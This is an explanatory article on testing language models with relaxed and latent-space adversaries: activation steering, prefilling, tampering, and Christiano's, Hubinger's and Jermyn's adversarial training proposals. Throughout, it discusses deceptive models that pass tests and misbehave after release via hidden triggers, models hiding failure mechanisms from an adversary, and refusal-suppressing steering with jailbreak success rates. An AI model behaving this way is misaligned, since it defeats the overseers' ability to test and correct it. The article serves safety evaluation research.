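# Latent-space and relaxed adversaries as conservative tests of AI systems

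## Background: what testing by prompts can show, and what attacking activations adds

Developers test a language model before release mostly by writing prompts and judging the replies. Nobody can write every prompt, so some testers also attack the model in ways that no user could, by changing the numbers inside the network while it runs, writing the opening of its reply, or retraining it. A test attacker with these extra powers is called a relaxed adversary. One that changes the internal numbers is also called a latent-space adversary, because values inside a network that users never see are usually called "latent". Testers use these stronger attacks because a model that behaves well under them might also behave well on inputs that nobody has thought of.

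Researchers disagree about whether that follows. The disagreement matters most for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who writes a safety case has to address untested inputs.

### How a prompt becomes a reply

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking its input from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its result back into the same vector. Each token position has its own residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.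 This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. For a single position, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + fₙ

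where hₙ is the residual stream after layer n, and aₙ and fₙ are the contributions of attention and feed-forward. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each possible next token, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole thing again.

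The later layers receive information about the prompt only through the residual stream. If two prompts produced the same vectors at every position after layer 10, everything from layer 11 onward would be identical too. So a tester who controls those vectors can control the output without changing the prompt. The other places to intervene are the embeddings, the text of the reply so far, and the weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes.

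### What a failed search for bad prompts shows

A successful search is conclusive, but a failed one proves much less. For capabilities, the 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats each task that a system completes as proof that the system can do at least that much.

*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of a cooking assistant that is asked how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of an oven. It answers both questions safely, so the measured risk is 0 out of 2. The tester then adds to the prompt that the kitchen has no utensils. Now the assistant might suggest using fingers to get the fries out, which raises the risk to 1 out of 2. When the tester adds that there are no gloves either, the assistant might also suggest taking the cake out with bare hands, and the risk becomes 2 out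 of 2. A tester who stopped earlier would have reported a lower risk, and testers using this procedure can't tell when they have found the worst prompt.

In symbols, let s(x) be the harm in the reply to prompt x, let X be the set of all prompts and T the set that the tester tried. Then

max of s over T ≤ max of s over X

and that is all. More testing can raise the left side toward the right, but only testing everything guarantees that they meet. Testing everything is hopeless. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The arithmetic is easy to check: a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of that length, against a common estimate of about 10⁸⁰ particles. And 20 tokens is a short prompt.

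Random sampling can estimate an average failure rate without covering every possible prompt, here as in other fields. If a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from the ones users will actually send and sees no failure, then the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever goes on inside the model. That still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the scale of deployment. The forecast depends on the test queries resembling the later ones, though, and an attacker chooses prompts that do not resemble ordinary traffic.

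Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, in the worst case, sampling cannot reliably reveal whether a system has rare failures. Their tester queries a black box whose inputs are n-bit strings, can choose each query based on earlier answers, and must estimate how many inputs fail. They compare a box that never fails with one that fails on a randomly placed block of W consecutive inputs. A tester who makes Q queries hits the block with probability at most Q × W / 2ⁿ. With 100-bit inputs, a million failing inputs and a trillion queries, that probability is below one in a trillion, so the tester almost always gets the same answers from both boxes. Knowing that the box is simple does not help, because a small circuit can produce the failing block.

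The theorem is about Boolean circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but have not proved it. They also note that testing can still work if structure ties the untested inputs to the tested ones. Parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd, have such structure. Any incorrect parity function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. Random tests are not guaranteed to expose a language model's errors in this way.

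The closest thing in practice to the hidden block is a backdoor (or trojan), a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be almost anything, so a tester who does not know it has little to guide the search. A more familiar problem is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, list varieties that include persuasion, role-play, rarely used languages, encoded text, pictures made of keyboard characters and gibberish. They describe developers as updating their models each time a new exploit appears. They hope that activations are more compressed and more abstract than text, so that a failure which is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing the activations directly. This hypothesis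 needs testing, but if it is right, attacks on activations would supply some of the missing structure.

### Powers that a tester can add

The relaxations below run roughly from the least access to the most.

In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, usually words of agreement, and the model continues from there. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can do this, and can also switch off outside filters. With a hosted model, it depends on the provider. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's Claude models stopped accepting a prefilled final reply with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic still uses prefilling in its own tests, and reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible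 to it than Sonnet 4.6. For these models, prefilling is now a relaxed attack, because it gives the tester an ability that ordinary users no longer have.

An ordinary prompt can place only one of the vocabulary's fixed embedding vectors at each position. A tester who perturbs embeddings can place any nearby vector there, including vectors between tokens that correspond to no text. This wider choice makes the attack stronger. The attack is also easier to carry out, because the tester can shift a vector slightly in the most harmful direction, which is impossible with discrete tokens.

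**Perturbing the activations.** The tester adds a vector δ, called a latent perturbation, to the residual stream after some layer, so that h becomes h + δ. A perturbation budget limits δ, commonly to a length of at most ε, and also fixes the layers and positions where the tester may add it. Without a budget, the tester could overwrite the model's state with anything. A search algorithm normally picks a new δ for each case. In activation steering, by contrast, the tester adds one fixed direction throughout, chosen to strengthen or suppress a trait or belief. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single direction was enough to turn a chat model's refusals on or off.

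A tester can also fine-tune the model's weights, often on a handful of examples. Che and colleagues class fine-tuning, attacks on activations, and pruning (removing some of the weights) as model tampering attacks. Fine-tuning changes the function that the network computes, while a latent perturbation changes only the activations in one run. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the tester therefore has to consider whether the extra training uncovered the behaviour or taught it.

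**Removing the safeguards.** Developers also test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have no safety training and comply with requests that the released model would refuse. Anthropic ran a helpful-only version of its Mythos 5.1 model in a test of automated influence campaigns. It scored in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people being influenced were simulated. Such a test measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but not how hard it would be to get past the released model's refusals by prompting.

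Whether any of these powers is "extra" depends on the deployment. If a model's weights are public or stolen, attackers have all of these powers, and a tampering test is realistic. Che and colleagues separate this case from the harder question of what tampering reveals about a model that outsiders can reach only through text.

### Reachable states and imposed states

For the text-only case the argument needs two sets. Fix a layer. Let R be the reachable states, meaning the residual-stream states at that layer which some real input produces. Let P be the states that the adversary can impose there. Since the later layers depend on nothing but the state, a failure in the output is a property of the state, and the reasoning goes like this:

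1. P contains every member of R.
2. No state in P leads to a failure.
3. So no real input leads to a failure.

The inference is valid even if P is far too large. An over-approximation is a set that contains all of R and usually some unreachable states. Its only drawback for a tester is false alarms, which are failures that no real input can cause. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every latent state, and they rely on the extra states to make up for the failures that developers did not foresee.

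The problem is in the first two steps. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so R is a finite set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. P is usually a set of small balls around the states that a few hundred or a few thousand prompts produced. Such a P can leave out most of R even though it contains infinitely many states.

In the second step, the tester searches P without checking all of it. Let m be the worst harm that the search finds. Then m ≤ max over P, because the search may have missed something worse, and max over R ≤ max over P, if P really does contain R. These inequalities don't determine whether m is above or below max over R, the worst harm that a prompt could cause. Searching activations therefore has the same limitation as searching prompts, since each gives only a lower bound on the worst harm in the set being searched.

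A toy network illustrates the two kinds of error. Its input is a number x between 0 and 1, and its one hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x. The reachable states form the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), where h₁ + h₂ = 1. The tester starts from the input x = 0, which gives the state (0, 1), and may move that state by up to 0.5 in any direction, so P is a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 1).

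Suppose first that the network is unsafe whenever h₁ + h₂ > 1.5. The tester's best attack raises each unit by about 0.354, which gives the state (0.354, 1.354) and a sum of 1.71. The test reports a failure, but this is a false alarm because no real input produces a sum above 1.

Now suppose that the adversary and its budget stay the same, but the network is unsafe whenever h₁ > 0.9. From (0, 1), the tester can raise h₁ only to 0.5, so the test would find no failure even if the tester checked every point of the disc. Yet the ordinary input x = 1 gives h₁ = 1, which is unsafe, and so is every other x above 0.9. This is a missed failure, because a real input can cause it but the relaxed adversary does not find it.

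A bigger budget helps with one error but worsens the other. To get from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the tester needs a budget of √2, about 1.41. P then contains all of R and the tester finds the second failure, but h₁ + h₂ can now reach 3, which makes the false alarm much larger. Starting from more inputs works better. Discs of radius √2/4 (about 0.354) around the states for x = 0, x = 0.5 and x = 1 just cover the line between them. The tester finds the real failure at x = 1 immediately, and the largest sum in any disc is exactly 1.5, which does not count as unsafe. This removes both errors with a smaller budget than at the start, but it works because anyone can draw the toy network's reachable states on paper, which nobody can do for a language model.

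### Three readings of a tampering test

On one view, testing against a strong enough adversary gives a conservative bound, because a model that withstands it will also withstand the weaker attacks available to users. Some versions of this idea let the attacker describe a possible input, called a pseudo-input, without anyone having to construct it. Che and colleagues defend a more empirical version, which they compare to engineers designing buildings for loads well beyond those of the intended use.

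A second view is that tampering results are evidence only about attackers with internal access. Mishra and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the network, that steering almost surely produces states that no prompt reproduces exactly. They warn against treating easy success with steering as a sign that prompts could do the same.

On the third view, a tampering result is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude 4.5, as Mishra and colleagues summarise them, show the appeal of this view. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but gave more when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested. This result gives a developer a reason to trust the standard tests less, even though it does not identify any dangerous prompt.

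## The case for testing against an adversary stronger than any real one

The idea of a stronger-than-real adversary grew out of a worry about rare disasters. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second program, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model to behave well on those inputs. If the adversary eventually stops finding failures, the developers hope that none remain.

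In Christiano's own illustration of how weak that hope can be, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A search of 2²⁴ seconds, or 194 days, finds the first 24 failures. Users who together run the model for a thousand times as long find about 34, so about ten failures appear only after release. To find each further ten, the developers would need another thousandfold increase in testing. Christiano therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier.

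The model has to meet a deliberately modest standard. Christiano calls it acceptability, and Evan Hubinger keeps the term in his 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's proposal. A model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high average reward should be good enough, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Below, "failure" means unacceptable behaviour.

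### Why clean trials are not enough

Testers could simply run the model many times and count failures. Hubinger works out how much reassurance a perfect record gives. Let p be the chance that the model behaves acceptably on any one use, and assume that p is the same every time and that uses are independent. Before testing, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After m trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives p the density (m+1)pᵐ. The chance that n further uses all go well is pⁿ averaged over that density:

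∫₀¹ pⁿ · (m+1)pᵐ dp = (m+1)/(m+n+1)

The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (m+1)/(m+n+1) = n/(m+n+1)

A developer who sees a million clean trials and then answers a million queries therefore has about an even chance of at least one failure. To bring the chance down to 1%, the trials have to outnumber the later queries by about 99 to 1, so a service that expects a billion queries needs 99 billion trials. Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, since a developer may have good reason to think random failures are rare. If it takes two failures to do real harm, a 1% risk drops to about 0.02%, by Hubinger's rough numerical estimate.

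All this assumes that the trials resemble the later uses, and a deceptive model would break that assumption. Such a model behaves well in training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursues those goals after release. If it can't tell a test from real use, the best it can do is fail at random and at a low rate. If p is its chance of behaving well each time, its chance of passing all m trials and then failing at least once in n uses is pᵐ(1 − pⁿ). This is largest when pⁿ = m/(m+n), which makes the chance of a failure after release n/(m+n), almost exactly the earlier formula. With m = n, the model passes testing half the time and then fails after release in half of those cases, so it succeeds at both one time in four.

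If a model can tell tests from real use, then however many tests it passes, it may still misbehave in real use. Hubinger's simplest example is a model that misbehaves only when the year is 2030. A tester who thinks of this can put a false date in the prompt, but some triggers are impossible to fake.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes. A computer can check two candidate factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the factors is so hard that nobody had done it when Hubinger wrote. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors. The model can easily check for them, but an adversary limited to real inputs would have to factor the number first. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly, and so knew that the factors cause the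 failure, would be unable to write them. If someone publishes the factors after the model is released, any user can paste them in and trigger the failure.

Hubinger adds a harder case, in which the trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. RSA-2048 has factors, so the adversary can prove that a failing input exists. It could not have proved this for the Riemann hypothesis trigger in 2019, because nobody knew whether a proof of the hypothesis existed. A model trained with this trigger in 2019 would have passed every test anyone could run at the time.

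These examples are contrived, but many ordinary facts about the future are also easier to recognise than to produce. For instance, no tester can write out next year's news in full detail.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano's answer is to let the adversary describe the input without writing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a pseudo-input, a condition that any real input either meets or does not. An overseer then has to judge, by examining the model, what it would do if the condition held. Hubinger quotes the two requirements that Christiano sets for any such scheme:

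1. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
2. If there are pseudo-inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

A wider choice of descriptions helps the adversary find failures, but it also gives the model more to withstand. Christiano would permit the description "an input that contains X" but rule out "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Every model fails on the second by definition, so training against it would teach the model nothing.

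Christiano also argued for allowing attacks that go beyond real inputs because they can make a proof of safety much shorter. Suppose a developer must show that x(1 − x) stays below 2 for every x between 0 and 1. The developer can't check every value, because there are infinitely many. But if the attacker can choose the two factors separately, each between 0 and 1, their product still can't exceed 1, which proves the claim. This attacker can set both x and 1 − x to 1, which no real input can do, so the bound of 1 is higher than the true maximum of 0.25. The difference doesn't matter when the limit is 2, but with a limit of 0.5 the same method would raise a false alarm.

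### Hubinger's adversary and checker

Hubinger turns the proposal into a training procedure. An overseer, written Amp(M), is a strengthened version of the model M. In the simplest case it is a person who can consult M while answering questions. The overseer does two jobs. As the adversary, it names a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable. As the checker C, it decides whether M really is unacceptable on α, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answer becomes a penalty that training tries to reduce:

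L = C(M, α), where α = Adv(M)

This penalty treats a situation that arises daily and one that will never arise as equally serious. Hubinger therefore brings in probabilities, using the approximation

P(failure) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(failure | α)

P(α) is the chance that a deployment input fits the description α, and P(failure | α) is the chance that the model fails on such an input. The new penalty is the product of the overseer's estimates of these two probabilities for the α that the adversary proposes.

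For a medical assistant, α might be "the message says that the hospital's computers are down". If one message in 10,000 fits that description and the model fails on half of those, the product is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 50 expected failures in a million messages. A tester who draws 10,000 messages at random will see about one that fits, and has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If an adversary names the situation, the overseer can check it directly.

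Including the probabilities makes it less important to forbid unfair descriptions. For a good model, the inputs that would make it want to kill everyone are vanishingly unlikely, so the product stays small. But the overseer now has to estimate that likelihood. Hubinger accepts that the adversary could even offer "an input on which M is unacceptable", which would leave the overseer with all of the work. Some of the estimates are hard to make. For example, an overseer in 2019 would have had to estimate how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was to appear while the model was in use.

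The approximation itself is not conservative. For any α, the product is the chance that an input fits α and the model fails on it, which can't be more than the total chance of failure. Suppose that the medical assistant has a hundred separate weaknesses like the one above, with no overlap. It will fail about 5,000 times in a million messages, while the best description of any single weakness accounts for only 50. An adversary who may join descriptions with "or" can close the gap, because the two sides are equal once some α covers every failure. (Hubinger's footnote asks for an α that matches the failures exactly, which is stricter than necessary. "Any input at all" also gives equality, though it tells the overseer nothing.)

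So the safety margin has to come from the overseer. Hubinger asks for four things:

- When the overseer puts the risk below some level ε, the risk really is below ε.
- For any model whose risk is above ε, there is a description that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- There is a good model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently recognise as good.

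The overseer should start out uncertain and stay uncertain unless it can see enough of the model's workings to know that it would notice a problem. The procedure is conservative in that an opaque model fails by default. A good model must therefore be verifiably good, which is the fourth requirement and the one Hubinger considers most critical. Meeting it depends on tools for reading what a network computes, and Hubinger thinks the approach has little chance of working without them.

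Another problem is that the overseer is built from the model it oversees, so if M is deceptive, Amp(M) may be too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version of M that the developers already trust, and checking often enough that no later version becomes able to deceive it between checks.

### From descriptions to activations

Hubinger's scheme needs an overseer that can predict how a model would behave in situations that nobody can present to it. Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Latent Adversarial Training* proposes a relaxed adversary that doesn't need such predictions. Christiano had already listed the idea in 2018. He suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation, but with limits, since too much control would make failure trivial.

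Jermyn calls the model the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Training repeats three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input, producing activations and an output.
2. The Surgeon looks for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do badly.
3. The training software updates the Agent to do better despite that change, which it holds fixed during the update.

The Surgeon might follow the gradient, which measures how the harm responds to a small change in each activation, or try random changes and keep the most harmful. Neither method requires factoring RSA-2048, because the Agent presumably has an internal switch that records whether the input contains the factors, and the Surgeon only has to find and flip it. Jermyn likens the changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can force the thought of hurting people on the Agent while the input is harmless, and training can then teach the Agent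 not to act on it.

A latent perturbation serves as a pseudo-input. It stands in for an input that would put the network in roughly the same state, and testers don't need to know what that input is or whether one exists.

An argument of Christiano's gives some reason to expect that a Surgeon who starts from ordinary inputs is searching close to the switch. He separated benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. A malign failure takes intelligence, and training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore already be running in ordinary use, and only the condition that makes it cause harm is missing.

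The tension Christiano described between the two requirements also arises in deciding how much the Surgeon may change. If a model is meant never to write the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the last layer can always make the model fail by pushing the activations toward that word. A Surgeon that always succeeds has too much freedom, so Jermyn would keep it out of the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any one layer, and cap the size of each change, for example at +5. Developers could find workable limits on small models, then start training with tight limits and loosen them as the Agent improves. Jermyn also wants the Surgeon to be simple, more like a program that tests software with random data than like another neural network, because a complicated Surgeon might have goals of its own. Casper and colleagues later tried latent adversarial training in experiments.

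### Testing beyond the expected stress

Che and colleagues argue from engineering practice that safety-critical systems should face stresses in testing at least as extreme as those in use. The corresponding hypothesis for language models is that if a person who can modify a model's activations or retrain its weights struggles to get harmful help from it, someone who can only send it text should struggle more.

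Developers have left tampering attacks out of their tests even when outsiders could tamper with the model. Che and colleagues note that Meta's testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before their public release reportedly included no such attacks. For models that outsiders reach only through text, the hypothesis needs evidence. Nobody can test a model on attacks that are still unknown, so Che and colleagues substituted known prompt attacks that had not been used in training the models. They found that the success of some tampering attacks predicts the success of these prompt attacks.

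This claim is weaker than Hubinger's because it describes how attacks have compared so far and doesn't guarantee anything about the next one. It also covers different failures. By Christiano's definition, most jailbreaks are benign, even when the reply is harmful, because the system is serving an outside attacker and has no unintended goal of its own. Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Christiano's optimism rests on special features of malign failures, so developers can't rely on it if they want a worst-case guarantee against jailbreaks.

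### How anyone would know that the search was good enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano that an adversary with enough extra information might well find every way a system could fail. But a developer would need a strong argument to know that the search had missed nothing, and Shah saw no reason to expect one.

Christiano has described a less demanding target: any existing failure should be much more likely to come up in adversarial training than in deployment. How good the adversary must be then depends on how likely failures were to begin with. Suppose it finds an existing failure 99% of the time. If a tenth of models trained in a certain way have a dangerous failure, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a given model has one from 10% to about 0.1%. But if 99% of such models have one, the same result still leaves a chance of about 50%. This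 weakens Shah's objection but doesn't remove it, because the calculation depends on the 99% figure, and testers can measure the adversary's success only on failures they already know about, such as ones they planted.

Others doubt that any useful model could meet Christiano's first requirement. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expects that "most worst-case assumptions make the problem entirely impossible", and has more faith in assumptions based on experiment. The commenter also thought that the techniques then available couldn't make language models fully robust, even against ordinary inputs. A relaxed adversary is harder to withstand. If no useful model can withstand one, every useful model fails the test and the results don't help a developer choose between them.

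### Whether the adversary's task is really easier

The case for a latent adversary depends on the assumption that finding effective changes to activations is easier than finding a bad input. One commenter on Jermyn's post denies this without giving a reason. The denial seems too strong as a general claim, since Che and colleagues needed fewer passes through the network for tampering attacks than for the best prompt attacks in their experiments. But the doubt is reasonable for rare triggers, as another commenter's example shows. Suppose that one activation stays near 0 in ordinary use and jumps to 100 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear. A Surgeon who may add at most 5 to any activation can't produce that jump directly. It would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into this one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter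 proposes limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Jermyn agreed that this was a good point.

A budget of any shape fails if the model has no switch for the Surgeon to flip. Suppose the model stores its harmful behaviour in encrypted form, with the factors of RSA-2048 as the key. A Surgeon who makes the network register that the factors are present still can't trigger the behaviour, because the later layers need the factors themselves. Jermyn thinks such encryption is unlikely in a model that isn't actively trying to deceive, but the method is meant for deceptive models. He concedes that it is too late once a model is robustly deceptive, and hopes instead to train against the Surgeon from the start, while any deception is still crude. That assumes deception develops gradually, as Jermyn acknowledged when a reader raised it. Training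 against a weak Surgeon might also encourage concealment, since a model can lower its penalty either by becoming safe or by moving the switch to where the Surgeon doesn't look.

Pseudo-inputs raise a similar worry. In mathematics and computing, proposing a solution is usually much harder than checking one, and relaxed adversarial training seems to give the adversary the harder task of finding a situation in which the model would fail, while the model only has to recognise it. The best reply is that a model that fails when it detects a particular trigger must already contain some representation of that trigger. The adversary can then extract the trigger from the model instead of inventing it, if the tools for reading networks are good enough. This works for a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because the test for those factors is somewhere in its weights.

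Letting the adversary read the model's internals works less well for what Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment. A model of this kind behaves well only because it has not yet thought something through, and it would begin to deceive if given more time or a new fact about its situation. It contains no trigger for the adversary to read, so the adversary would have to predict where the model's reasoning would lead in circumstances neither has yet considered.

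## The case that failures under internal tampering say little about prompts

An adversary that edits activations can trigger harmful behavior without knowing which input would trigger it, but it can also trigger behavior that no input would. Because of this possibility, Mishra and colleagues want benchmarks to have separate results for how easily prompts break a model and how easily someone with internal access can break it. They are concerned with models that users can reach only through text.

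### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

The argument starts from the fact that there are finitely many prompts, so the reachable states are isolated points in a continuous space. Suppose a tester adds a random vector v, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the state of the first token. The result matches a reachable state only if v equals the difference between two reachable states. There are finitely many such differences, so the steered state almost surely (with probability 1) matches no state that a prompt can produce.

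Testers don't usually steer with random vectors, though. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. This difference-of-means vector comes from the same weights as the states it might hit, so nobody can treat it as an independent random draw. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues adapt a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. "Injective" means that distinct prompts produce distinct activations. For two prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final-token states in a model with weights θ. The proof then goes as follows:

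1. Every standard part of a transformer is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. So h is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper.
3. h is not zero everywhere, and a single choice of weights is enough to show it. If the prompts differ in their last token, let the network pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, let one attention head copy information from the first position where they differ.
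4. Developers draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution, which misses a set with no volume with probability one.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into one without. The weights therefore still miss the set after any finite number of training steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for counterexamples by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts in each model, and found no two prompts with the same final-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Their algorithm SipIt uses these gaps to recover a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly on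 GPT-2 Small.

For steering, Mishra and colleagues replace h with

g(θ) = ‖(r + v) − r′‖²

where r is the state just before the tester adds v, and r′ is the natural state that some candidate prompt produces. If g is above zero for even one choice of weights, steps 2, 4 and 5 apply as before. Their first theorem covers random vectors. The second covers difference-of-means vectors, provided that each contrast set has at least two prompts, that the sets are not all of one length, and that no position holds the same token throughout a set.

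Mishra and colleagues say that all practical contrast sets meet these conditions. The last condition looks doubtful for chat models, because their shared template starts every prompt with the same tokens. This gap can probably be fixed, since tokens shared by both sets tend to cancel when the tester subtracts one set's average from the other's.

The third theorem deals with an adversary who chooses v to force a match. This is easy at one position, where v only has to equal the difference between the two states. But the same v is also added at the next position, where a match would almost surely need a different vector, so the two runs separate immediately. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary who may pick a new perturbation at every position. With a large enough budget, that adversary could copy another prompt's states and reproduce its behaviour exactly. Latent perturbations can therefore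 land on reachable states, although nothing in particular makes a search through a continuous space stop at one.

### Looking for a matching prompt anyway

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with roughly a billion parameters or fewer. They used two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusal and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. For each vector, they recorded the steered activations for ten prompts and gave them to SipIt, which tries to recover a prompt from its activations. SipIt had recovered every prompt from its natural activations, but it failed at the first token every time with the steered ones.

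That failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The natural state at the first position depends on a single token, so SipIt had only one state per vocabulary token to compare with the steered state. The same steered state might arise at a later position in a longer prompt, where SipIt doesn't search for it.

What happened when they forced SipIt to accept the nearest token is more informative. In most cases this gave back the original prompt, even under strong steering, and the model answered that prompt in its normal, unsteered way. A little algebra suggests why. If r is the original token's state and r′ is another token's, then

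‖r + v − r′‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖r − r′‖² + 2v·(r − r′)

The squared distance to the original token is ‖v‖², so the other token is nearer only if v points strongly toward it, which apparently seldom happens. This makes sense, because a direction that represents a general trait such as refusal should have little to do with which word is present. It also means that looking for the nearest single token is a poor way to find a prompt with the same effect.

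In the next experiment, Mishra and colleagues used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing. But its activations on the test request and reply were further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. The prompts and the steering vector had stopped the same refusals through different internal changes.

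This supports the claim about states, but it gives developers little reassurance, because steering had shown that the model's refusals were fragile and prompts then got past them. In a smaller trial, the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word when a prompt supplied the text and told it to. The activations still didn't match, so a prompt can evidently produce the same output without producing the same state.

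### Exact matches and nearby ones

The theorems apply to a steering vector v of any size, even one a billionth of a unit long, which would almost never change a word of the output. So a steered state that no prompt can reach can still produce the same output as some prompt.

The toy network from the background section also shows this with a failure. Its reachable states are those with h₁ + h₂ = 1, and in the second case it is unsafe whenever h₁ > 0.9. A tester who imposes the state (0.95, 0.06), which no input produces, finds a failure. But the input x = 0.95 produces (0.95, 0.05), which is also unsafe.

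Ruling out a real failure requires knowing how far the steered state is from the nearest reachable one and how quickly harm changes in between. Suppose harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If a steered state has harm 0.9 and a reachable state lies 0.1 away, the reachable state has harm of at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their steered states were far from the natural states they compared them with, but those natural states came from a tiny fraction of all prompts.

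The theorems also assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Mishra and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, though a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results. Even ordinary 16-bit storage weakens the counting argument. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, so a single position has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries nearly 17 bits. Once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Counting alone therefore can't show that a particular steered state is unreachable on a real machine, though this doesn't mean that any such state is reachable.

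### A model that resisted a prompt attack and failed under steering

Comparing models' behavior avoids the question of exact internal states. Mishra and colleagues gave 572 harmful requests to seven models, first with no attack, then with a simple prompt attack, then with steering. One of the models was a Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained with latent adversarial training (LAT).

| Model | No attack | Prompt-side attack | Steering |
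|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

This is the most direct evidence for separate reporting. A single score combining the last two columns would hide that LAT had stopped the prompt-side attack completely. Given the zero, that attack's true success rate on requests like these is probably below about 0.5%, but a different prompt might still succeed, so nobody knows how many of the steering failures are false alarms. The scoring also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include some useless replies.

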